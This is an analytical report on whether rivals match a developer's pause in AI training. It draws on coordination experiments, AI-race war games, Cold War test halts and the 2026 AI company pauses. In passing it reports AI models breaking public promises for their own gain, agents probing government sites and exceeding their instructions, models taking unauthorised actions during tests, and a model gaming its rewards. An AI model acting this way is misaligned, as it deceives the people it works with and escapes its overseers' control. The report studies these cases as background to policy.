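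Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* used a game with that feature. Some players sent a message before choosing, while others chose first and then sent a message about the choice. Messages were very effective when sent before the choice and less effective when sent after it. If Aumann was right, they should have been worthless in either order. The order may have mattered because people who have not yet chosen can persuade themselves, as well as their partner, to cooperate.

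Clark, Kay and Sefton found further support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), where messages improved coordination less when players had a reason to mislead. These results suggest that rivals would give some credence to a promise to pause, and more if the developer made it before deciding how to use its chips. A developer that announces a halt after finishing its training run is more like Charness's players who chose before sending their messages.

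### Will anyone follow the first to stop?

*Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) examines why people might follow a first mover, as rivals might follow a developer that stops first. Each of two players had one unit to keep or contribute. A contributed unit paid each player 0, 0.75 or 1.5 units, with equal probability. In the main treatment, only the leader knew the return, and the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding.

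Without any information, the follower expects a contribution to return 0.75 and is better off keeping the unit. If the leader contributes whenever the return is 0.75 or 1.5, a follower who sees a contribution expects a return of 1.125 and is better off contributing too. When the return is 0.75, the leader slightly misleads the follower, who would keep the unit if she knew the true return, but both end up with 1.5 units instead of 1.

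The experiment's results broadly fit this logic. Followers tended to copy informed leaders, and both players earned more than when they chose at the same time. When both knew the return in advance, having one player go first brought no such improvement. Going first seems to have helped mainly by conveying information, and little by setting an example.

A developer that stops training may influence its rivals more if it has seen alarming results that they have not. If all developers already agree about the danger, stopping first may achieve little.

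Some people will cooperate just because others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it, or 0.4 to each member of the group if contributed, so a selfish player would keep everything. The students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Half gave more as the others gave more, and 30 percent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 14 percent gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then less as it rose further.

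The game had the payoffs of a four-player prisoner's dilemma, but half of the students played it as if it were a stag hunt. Some chief executives may do the same. If half of them would, and a pause needed three particular rivals to join, the chance that all three would play this way is one in eight. Most of the students who reciprocated gave a little less than the others' average, which would gradually reduce cooperation.

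### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment closer to this report's subject. In each round, paired online participants chose Safe to move one step or Unsafe to move one and a half, then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the winner received 100 points, worth £2. The winner could also lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe moves. The researchers set the maximum probability at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The experiment was completed by 340 people.

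The table compares participants' choices after the first round with the predictions of a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

| Maximum chance of losing everything | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

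The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but found no such difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. If developers are equally insensitive to the level of risk, better evidence of danger may change their behaviour less than the belief threshold suggests, at least when only the winner is at risk.

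The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's next move, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed. A player who is about level with the rival and has just chosen Safe might have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival also chose Safe. By the main estimate, that chance rises to about 65 percent if the rival chose Unsafe. A second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier throughout, puts it at about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

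The evidence for the finding in the experiment's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and that result was significant only when the analysis included first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, slightly more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that players copy each other's restraint and recklessness than that players who are behind always take more risks. Players also kept advancing when they chose Safe, so the choice was more like moving at a controlled pace than pausing.

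### War games

Experts who role-play running AI companies and governments show little restraint. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, split among two governments and two technology companies. They raced to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams committed to their moves before seeing one another's and could keep some secret.

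In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the option of delaying for safety reasons, and no team took it. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research resources chose to cheat. Teams playing companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves.

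At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. But a game took less than five hours on average, which left little time to build trust. Teams usually made the crucial decision near the last turn, when cheating can no longer be punished, so theory also predicts cheating there. A dice roll determined whether the finished system was safe, and the players suffered no real harm if a bad roll led to catastrophe.

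The evidence also comes from the memories of three facilitators who helped design the game and filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. Without a comparison group, the games cannot show whether a visible pause by one team would have changed what the others did. But they suggest that knowing about the danger and talking about it sincerely do not make people stop when they are about to win.

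### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to use language models, which can play far more games than people can at little cost, as stand-ins for human players. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same AI race as the online participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

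The models also reacted to different things. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two Gemini models. A researcher simulating rivals' reactions to a pause could therefore get opposite answers by changing the model. The results also depend largely on what the researcher assumes about the company's executive. When GPT-5-nano was leading in races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time if its executive was described as cautious and 63 percent of the time if the executive was described as liking risk.

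A model may also fail to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. It correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 percent. Stronger models would probably do much better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

Even models that play competently may be poor substitutes for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares model agents with human players in repeated social dilemmas and finds that the agents can match people's behavior as a group without matching it individually. This is a serious problem for simulating an AI race, where a few individuals make the decisions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises when it serves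 their interests, so simulations might also make promises to pause look less reliable than they would be between people.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The laboratory games test parts of a pause separately, mostly on students or online workers playing for a few dollars. None of them lets a player visibly stop and later start again, as a developer does when it pauses training.

The effect of public announcements seems likely to carry over to companies, since it relies on people's ordinary ability to notice what others can see, but the exact percentages almost certainly won't. The players in the baker game and in Cooper and colleagues' experiment knew the payoffs and knew that both sides would gain by coordinating. Developers disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much the winner would gain. A rival that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to behave like the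 90 percent of bakers who responded to a loudspeaker. The students who gave tokens to a common pot are a better guide to what that rival might do.

Students also decide alone. A chief executive who wants to match a rival's pause may have to persuade a board and investors who would prefer to take the rival's customers, and a government may want the company to continue. This makes company decisions slower. They can also be harder to reverse, because employees, journalists and regulators can hold a company to its announcement for years, while a student's message lasts only until the session ends.

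An experiment with hundreds of participants can estimate fairly well how people behave on average, but only a handful of people run frontier developers, and they are not a random sample. They have all chosen to compete, so they may be less likely to reciprocate a pause than the students, half of whom did. Some also say they fear the technology more than most people do, which might make them more willing to stop. A developer deciding whether to pause would learn more from how three or four particular rivals have behaved in the past than from these averages.

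## What happened when governments and scientists paused in front of their rivals?

Governments and scientists have stopped dangerous work in front of their rivals several times since the Second World War, with far higher stakes than in laboratory games. Nuclear powers halted bomb tests in 1958, 1963 and 1985, and withdrew thousands of weapons in 1991. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. Biologists put off risky experiments in 1974 and again in 2012. In five of these seven cases, the rivals followed, at least for a time.

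### The first halt in nuclear testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from the tests alarmed people worldwide. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing on its own. It had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little by stopping, and they embarrassed Washington. The United States went ahead with its tests.

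President Eisenhower had good reason to suspect a publicity stunt, because in 1954 he had told his own advisers that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". But he also wanted testing to stop, and he agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that experts from both sides should first work out what outsiders could detect. The experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too.

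This was a conditional commitment, a promise to pause if named others also paused. All three countries rushed through some last tests in September and October and then stopped. The conditional offer succeeded five months after a solo halt had failed to get the Americans to stop. The Geneva report probably helped, because scientists from both sides had written it together and each government knew that the other had the same estimate of how hard it would be to cheat.

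Nobody built the network. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and for a long time the Soviets demanded what amounted to a veto over the visits. New American data wrongly suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes, and critics of the halt worked out elaborate ways the Soviets might be cheating. Khrushchev was at least partly hiding weakness, though his secrecy looked like a sign of cheating. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

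The halt lasted almost three years anyway. Khrushchev ended it on 1 September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. Neither side had caught the other cheating. President Kennedy resumed underground tests about two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, which suggests that the weapons laboratories were catching up on many tests the halt had postponed.

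### Kennedy, Osgood and the treaty of 1963

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed a way out of the arms race that didn't start with a treaty. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other side to answer with a concession of its own choosing. It then makes the concession on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing. If the other side answers, the next concession can be bigger. If it doesn't, the first side tries a few more small ones before giving up, and it always keeps enough weapons to retaliate.

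The essay *Unilateral Initiatives* points out that the arms race itself grew out of unilateral steps, as each country built more when it learned or suspected that the other had done so. Osgood hoped to run the same process in reverse, creating what an article from Harvard's Belfer Center calls a "tension-reduction race".

Osgood's small steps address the fear of stopping alone, because a country that is wrong about its rival loses very little. But a country that meant to cheat later could take the same steps with little to lose, which is the problem Kydd identified. Osgood relied on repetition to solve it, because a hostile government might make one small gesture but would find a long series harder to keep up.

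In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". Eight weeks later the American, British and Soviet governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two superpowers also cut their production of nuclear explosives, their defence budgets and their front-line troops in Central Europe, according to the Belfer Center.

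In a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world trial of Osgood's kind of strategy. He stressed that most of the concessions had little military importance. Khrushchev, for instance, said he would stop building strategic bombers, which the Soviet Union probably meant to phase out anyway. Etzioni thought such gestures could still reduce suspicion enough for serious negotiations to begin. If he was right, gestures that give up little can do more than the theory of costly signals predicts. He also thought the Kennedy administration itself ended the experiment in late 1963, because Western hopes were running too high, West Germany was objecting and an election was coming.

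Khrushchev had several other reasons to sign the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war in October 1962. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he was also politically desperate and needed relief from the expense of the arms race. Burr and Montford describe Soviet fears of a West German bomb and report that the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

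The timing helps a little to separate these explanations. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. The shock of Cuba alone can't explain why he kept refusing for more than six months after the crisis. The speech fits the date much better, but so do the quarrel with China, which was getting worse that summer, and the failure of talks on a complete ban, which left the limited one as the only treaty on offer. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also been exchanging secret messages, so Kennedy was not guessing blindly when he spoke. The speech probably influenced when Khrushchev agreed more than whether he wanted to.

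The treaty succeeded partly because it did not ban underground tests. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside the country, so they did not have to settle their dispute over inspectors. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included better monitoring. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964, but the superpowers kept to the treaty. They were so far ahead that a Chinese test did not make their own restraint much more dangerous. They also continued to develop weapons through underground tests, which became routine.

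### Gorbachev stops alone

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests. It began on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was due to last until the end of the year. He extended it in January 1986 and again in March, when he promised not to test until the United States did. The United States tested on 10 April. The Soviet news agency said the next day that the halt was over, but Gorbachev extended it again after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. In August he extended it to the end of 1986, even though the United States had not met his condition.

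American officials gave several reasons for refusing to join. The White House wanted better verification first and invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada with any instruments they liked, according to a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985). Conservative critics doubted Gorbachev's motives. The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Nuclear Test Resolution* that he had stopped only after completing his tests for 1985, much as Khrushchev had in 1958.

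Neither objection seems to have been decisive. The Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site in the summer of 1986, and in December the Soviet government said it would accept on-site inspections (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The American answer stayed the same. In August a State Department spokesman had said a moratorium was "not in our security interests" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). If he meant it, the United States either was in a prisoner's dilemma or didn't want a joint halt, and trusting Gorbachev would not have changed its choice.

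Gorbachev thought that nobody had taken him seriously. In April 1986 he asked visiting members of Congress, referring to himself, "Why not test his intentions by accepting our proposal?", according to a record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986) records his officials' private views. Seven senior officials, including the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, sent this secret memorandum to the Communist Party's Central Committee that December.

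They wrote that the halt had brought large political benefits, but that the United States had carried out 23 tests during it and that extending it might harm Soviet security. They proposed resuming only after the first American test of 1987, and testing no more often than before the halt to keep the goodwill it had earned. They also recommended announcing the decision late in the week, when Western media covered world events most fully.

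An American who suspected propaganda would have found plenty of support in that memorandum. But the officials also regarded the halt as a real sacrifice, and by then it had lasted 16 months. FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, had noticed Gorbachev trying to reassure a Soviet public and military uneasy about stopping alone. He seems to have wanted both the publicity and the joint halt. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing about three weeks later (Owens, 1987, *U.S. Nuclear Testing*).

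### Disarming without a treaty in 1991

Four years later the two countries announced, in little more than a week, that they would give up thousands of weapons. A failed coup in August 1991 had left the Soviet Union close to collapse, and American officials worried about who would end up controlling its smaller nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer.

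Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts, a one-year halt in nuclear testing and a plan to shrink the armed forces by 700,000 people. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev listed the Soviet measures in his diary and noted with some satisfaction that they went further than the American ones. For once the two sides were competing to give up more, as Osgood had hoped.

Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes the pledges as politically rather than legally binding, and impossible to verify. They worked without inspectors partly because each government had its own reasons to get rid of the weapons. The Soviet Union was disintegrating, which made its tactical warheads a danger to its own government. Bush could also be fairly confident of a good reply, since his plan took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016).

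### Did Soviet officials believe that America had given up biological weapons?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would unconditionally end its biological weapons programme. The army destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters and handed laboratories over to cancer researchers. By the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership had approved an enormous expansion of its own programme, which would use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections, and it then violated the treaty until the Soviet Union dissolved.

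Soviet officials said they doubted the Americans. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured some of the former weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, interviewed scientists who had worked in it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all of them had attended KGB briefings that described a continuing American programme. The KGB never offered them any evidence, according to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

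American intelligence had encouraged the doubt. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the army used double agents to mislead the Soviets about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The rest of the government didn't know. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

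It is much less clear whether any of this changed Soviet policy. Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue in their book that Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they believed the Americans were doing so, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But none of the former Soviet scientists the two interviewed had heard of the false messages, and the messages do not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Their absence from those papers is weak evidence that they had no effect, because the papers date from some fifteen years after the decision, and the records of the decision remain secret.

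Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over, even if they didn't tell the people below them. Others had strong reasons to encourage the suspicion that it continued. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the party leadership, wanted money for genetics, which the Soviet state had suppressed for decades. He reportedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Both men could strengthen their case by pointing to a secret American programme, whether or not they believed in it.

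Many of the people who did the work probably sincerely doubted that the Americans had stopped, but the beliefs of the few who made the decision are unknown. If those leaders feared that the Americans were cheating, better proof of the American halt might have stopped them, but if they saw a chance to get ahead, it would have made that chance more attractive.

Proving that a programme had ended was also hard. Burning the old stocks in public showed that they were gone, but a government with a secret new programme could have burned them too. Soviet officials could always imagine that the work had moved to universities and private companies. A developer that shows visitors an idle data centre would have the same difficulty, because it could be training a model somewhere else.

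### When scientists stopped themselves

Scientists race one another for discoveries, but twice a group of leading researchers has asked everyone in their field to pause. In July 1974 eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg had already postponed his own experiment of the second kind.

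The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, so the people best placed to win the race were asking to stop it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium in the seven months before the meeting, but outsiders could not see every laboratory. The Soviet government had already secretly decided to apply genetic engineering to weapons, and outsiders could not have known whether its military biologists had paused too.

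In January 2012 the leading researchers on H5N1 bird flu announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made versions that passed between ferrets through the air, and plans to publish the work had caused an uproar. The scientists wanted time to explain the work to the public and to let governments review their rules, and the pause ended up lasting a year, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* (2013).

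The rival flu researchers paused together, so none of them had to stop first. Fouchier, Kawaoka and the Chinese virologist Hualan Chen all signed the letter that ended the pause, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues' *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. The 40 people who endorsed it were the same researchers who had stopped, CIDRAP News reported in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). They did not all restart together, because the letter allowed work to resume only in countries that had settled their safety rules, and the United States had not, according to HealthDay's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013). Kawaoka therefore agreed to let rivals abroad resume work while research in his own American laboratory was still on hold.

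These researchers could trust one another more easily than governments can. They all knew who could do the experiments, they depended on a few public funders, and they could hardly claim credit for a discovery without revealing when they had made it. An AI company, however, can profit from a model without publishing its training methods.

### Which halts did rivals match?

| Halt | Who moved first | Could rivals check? | Was it conditional? | What rivals seem to have believed | What they did |
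|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Soviet Union alone, then all three powers | Yes, except for smaller underground tests | The American offer was | First that it was a stunt, later that they could detect most cheating | Joined for almost three years |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | United States | Yes | Yes | That Kennedy was sincere | Soviet Union signed a treaty; France and China did not |
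| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States | Stocks, but not secret research | No | Scientists heard that it was false; leaders' beliefs unknown | Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven leading biologists | Only in open laboratories | No, but it lasted only until experts had reviewed the risks | That the danger might be real | Open laboratories stopped |
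| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Soviet Union | Mostly | From March 1986 | Critics saw a stunt | United States kept testing |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | United States | No | No, but Bush invited a reply | That Bush was sincere | Soviet Union matched it in eight days |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | Leading researchers together | Partly, through funders and journals | No, but it had a time limit | That the public needed reassurance | They had all stopped at once |

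The rivals that joined a halt generally had their own reasons to want one. Eisenhower had talked of a moratorium since 1954, and Gorbachev had proposed nuclear cuts years before Bush announced his. By contrast, the Reagan administration said it needed to test, and powerful people in Moscow wanted to build new biological weapons. This explanation is somewhat circular, because historians tend to judge a government's willingness partly by what it then did. But Eisenhower, Gorbachev and Reagan's officials had all made their preferences known beforehand, so a careful observer could have made fairly good forecasts in those cases.

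Verification had less effect than one might expect on whether rivals joined. The United States could detect most Soviet tests in 1986 and still refused to stop its own tests, while the cuts of 1991 went ahead without verification. Verification did affect how soon the other side learned the truth. Everyone knew within days that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, whereas the West had no insider's account of the full Soviet biological weapons programme until one of its directors defected in 1989. Whether a pause came with a condition doesn't explain which ones succeeded either, since Gorbachev's condition in 1986 achieved nothing.

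Rivals also joined more readily when a halt left them free to carry on with what they valued most. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, the 1991 cuts spared most long-range missiles, and the biologists put off only a few kinds of experiment. Rivals refused to join two of the three broader halts, and the third collapsed in 1961. Rivals may match a narrow pause because they give up so little by doing so, which is a problem for anyone who wants a pause to achieve a great deal.

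Seven cases can't support firm conclusions. If rivals matched five of the seven halts, an unrelated feature that is also present in five has a 1 in 21 chance of appearing in exactly the five that rivals matched. Someone who tries five such unrelated features has about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The cases aren't independent, since four involve the same two governments and their nuclear weapons. They are also famous, and a halt that rivals ignored is less likely to become famous. The count of five is debatable too, because it depends on when the halts are judged. An observer in 1960 would have called the first test halt a success, and one in 1975 would have said the same of the ban on biological weapons.

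These halts provide almost no evidence about what common knowledge adds, because all of them were public and there is no private halt to compare them with. At most, the 1969 and 1985 cases confirm that a public announcement isn't enough when the rival would rather continue.

Gorbachev's two halts to Soviet nuclear testing make a better comparison. The first lasted a year and a half, and the United States never joined it. He announced the second in October 1991, and within a year Congress had imposed a nine-month halt on American tests, which President Clinton then extended. The countries and the kind of halt were the same. If anything, the first halt was the greater sacrifice, since a bankrupt Soviet Union had less use for new weapons in 1991. But the Cold War had ended between the two halts, and Americans had much less to gain from testing.

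## What did rivals do when AI companies paused in 2026?

Three years earlier, frontier developers had ignored a public call to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. Elon Musk and many well-known AI researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

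A month before the letter, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power used for new models. The letter quoted this passage and said that point had come. No developer stopped. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but OpenAI may not have been ready to train it anyway. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month. Google released Gemini in December.

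The letter was so public that a lack of common knowledge can't explain why the developers carried on. Their leaders apparently didn't want the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

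In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead, the world could end up less safe. On this argument, pausing alone could harm everyone, not only the company that paused. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario on LessWrong, says the policy kept a narrower duty. If Anthropic is ahead and can't show that it has contained a catastrophic risk, it must delay until it can, or until it loses its lead.

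### What stopped, and when

Within six months of that change, both Anthropic and OpenAI had halted some of their work. OpenAI announced its first halt on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and disclosed more on 18 August. Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press covered OpenAI's September halt in a story carried by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the halt had ended. Amodei announced the latest delay in an essay on 30 November.

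| Announced | What stopped | For how long | Still in force when announced? | Reason given | What rivals did in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August, by OpenAI | Internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, that fell short of new security rules | Until each piece of work met the rules | Yes | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities | Anthropic said on 14 August that it needed no pause |
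| 18 August, by OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | No | The July incident and Astra's test results | Anthropic disclosed a halt of its own; Meta launched a new AI agent |
| 18 August, by OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date | Yes | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first | As above |
| 31 August, by Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, its own tests briefly, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Only in part | Its models' unauthorised actions during tests | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace |
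| About 26 September, by OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Over by 23 October | Yes | New reports of agents exceeding their instructions | No matching halt reported |
| 30 November, by Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Yes | A higher standard of safety; no incident | OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI the same day |

Press reports tended to make the halts sound broader than they were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic says on its own page that it paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported that OpenAI had suspended training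 on Astra, although OpenAI said some Astra training already met the new rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers.

A rival's engineers can read the original posts, but they can't assume the rest of the industry has read them. Most people who heard about these halts probably believe the broader version, which makes both companies look more willing to stop than they had shown themselves to be.

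Anthropic had also slowed down before any rival paused. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Outsiders learned about the April freeze at the end of August. In June, as described earlier, the company withdrew two models because of a White House directive. Developers evidently slow down for many unrelated reasons, and two delays will sometimes coincide by chance.

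### Did OpenAI's pause lead to Anthropic's?

Anthropic must have begun its pause before OpenAI announced its own, although Anthropic announced second and Nolan's headline had it following OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt on 18 August. By 31 August, only 13 days later, Anthropic had already resumed most of its reinforcement learning after a pause of "several weeks". Anthropic could have been responding to OpenAI's pause only if OpenAI had told it privately.

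The two halts probably overlapped. OpenAI's fell between its July incident and 18 August, and Anthropic's began after it reported three incidents on 30 July. On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of Anthropic's training was very likely on hold that day, but anyone at OpenAI who took the statement at face value would have thought that Anthropic was carrying on as normal.

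So the two companies seem to have stopped some training at the same time without either knowing about the other. In the electronic mail game, both players know of the danger but fail to act because they lack common knowledge. The companies acted without common knowledge because each had enough reason to stop regardless of the other. But they lost the chance to prolong the halt together, since neither could extend its own in response to one it hadn't heard about.

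Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents, and showed that Anthropic needed to strengthen its test environments. Anthropic learned about the technology from the disclosure, and would have learned the same thing if OpenAI had paused nothing.

OpenAI's announcement may also have encouraged Anthropic to disclose what it had done. Axios noted that Anthropic had recently said it had no immediate need to pause. After OpenAI published details of its halt, silence from Anthropic might have looked like carelessness, or concealment if the story had leaked. But Anthropic was investigating its incidents anyway and might have published the same account without OpenAI's example.

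### One cause for both pauses

The July incidents gave both companies a reason to stop, so the two pauses are weak evidence that either influenced the other. Suppose a company that has just had a serious incident has an 80 percent chance of pausing some training by itself and a 95 percent chance if a rival's pause influences it. Seeing the second company pause should then raise someone's confidence that it was influenced from 50 percent to only 54 percent. Now suppose the second company has had no incident, so its chance of pausing is 10 percent by itself and 50 percent if a rival's pause influences it. Seeing it pause should then raise that confidence from 50 percent to 83 percent.

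The companies' next moves also suggest that each was dealing with its own problems. If OpenAI had been pausing in the hope that Anthropic would join, Anthropic's statement of 14 August should have discouraged it, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest run four days later. Anthropic learned on 18 August that OpenAI was holding that run with no end date. A developer that wanted others to pause with it would have stayed stopped at that point, but Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of the month.

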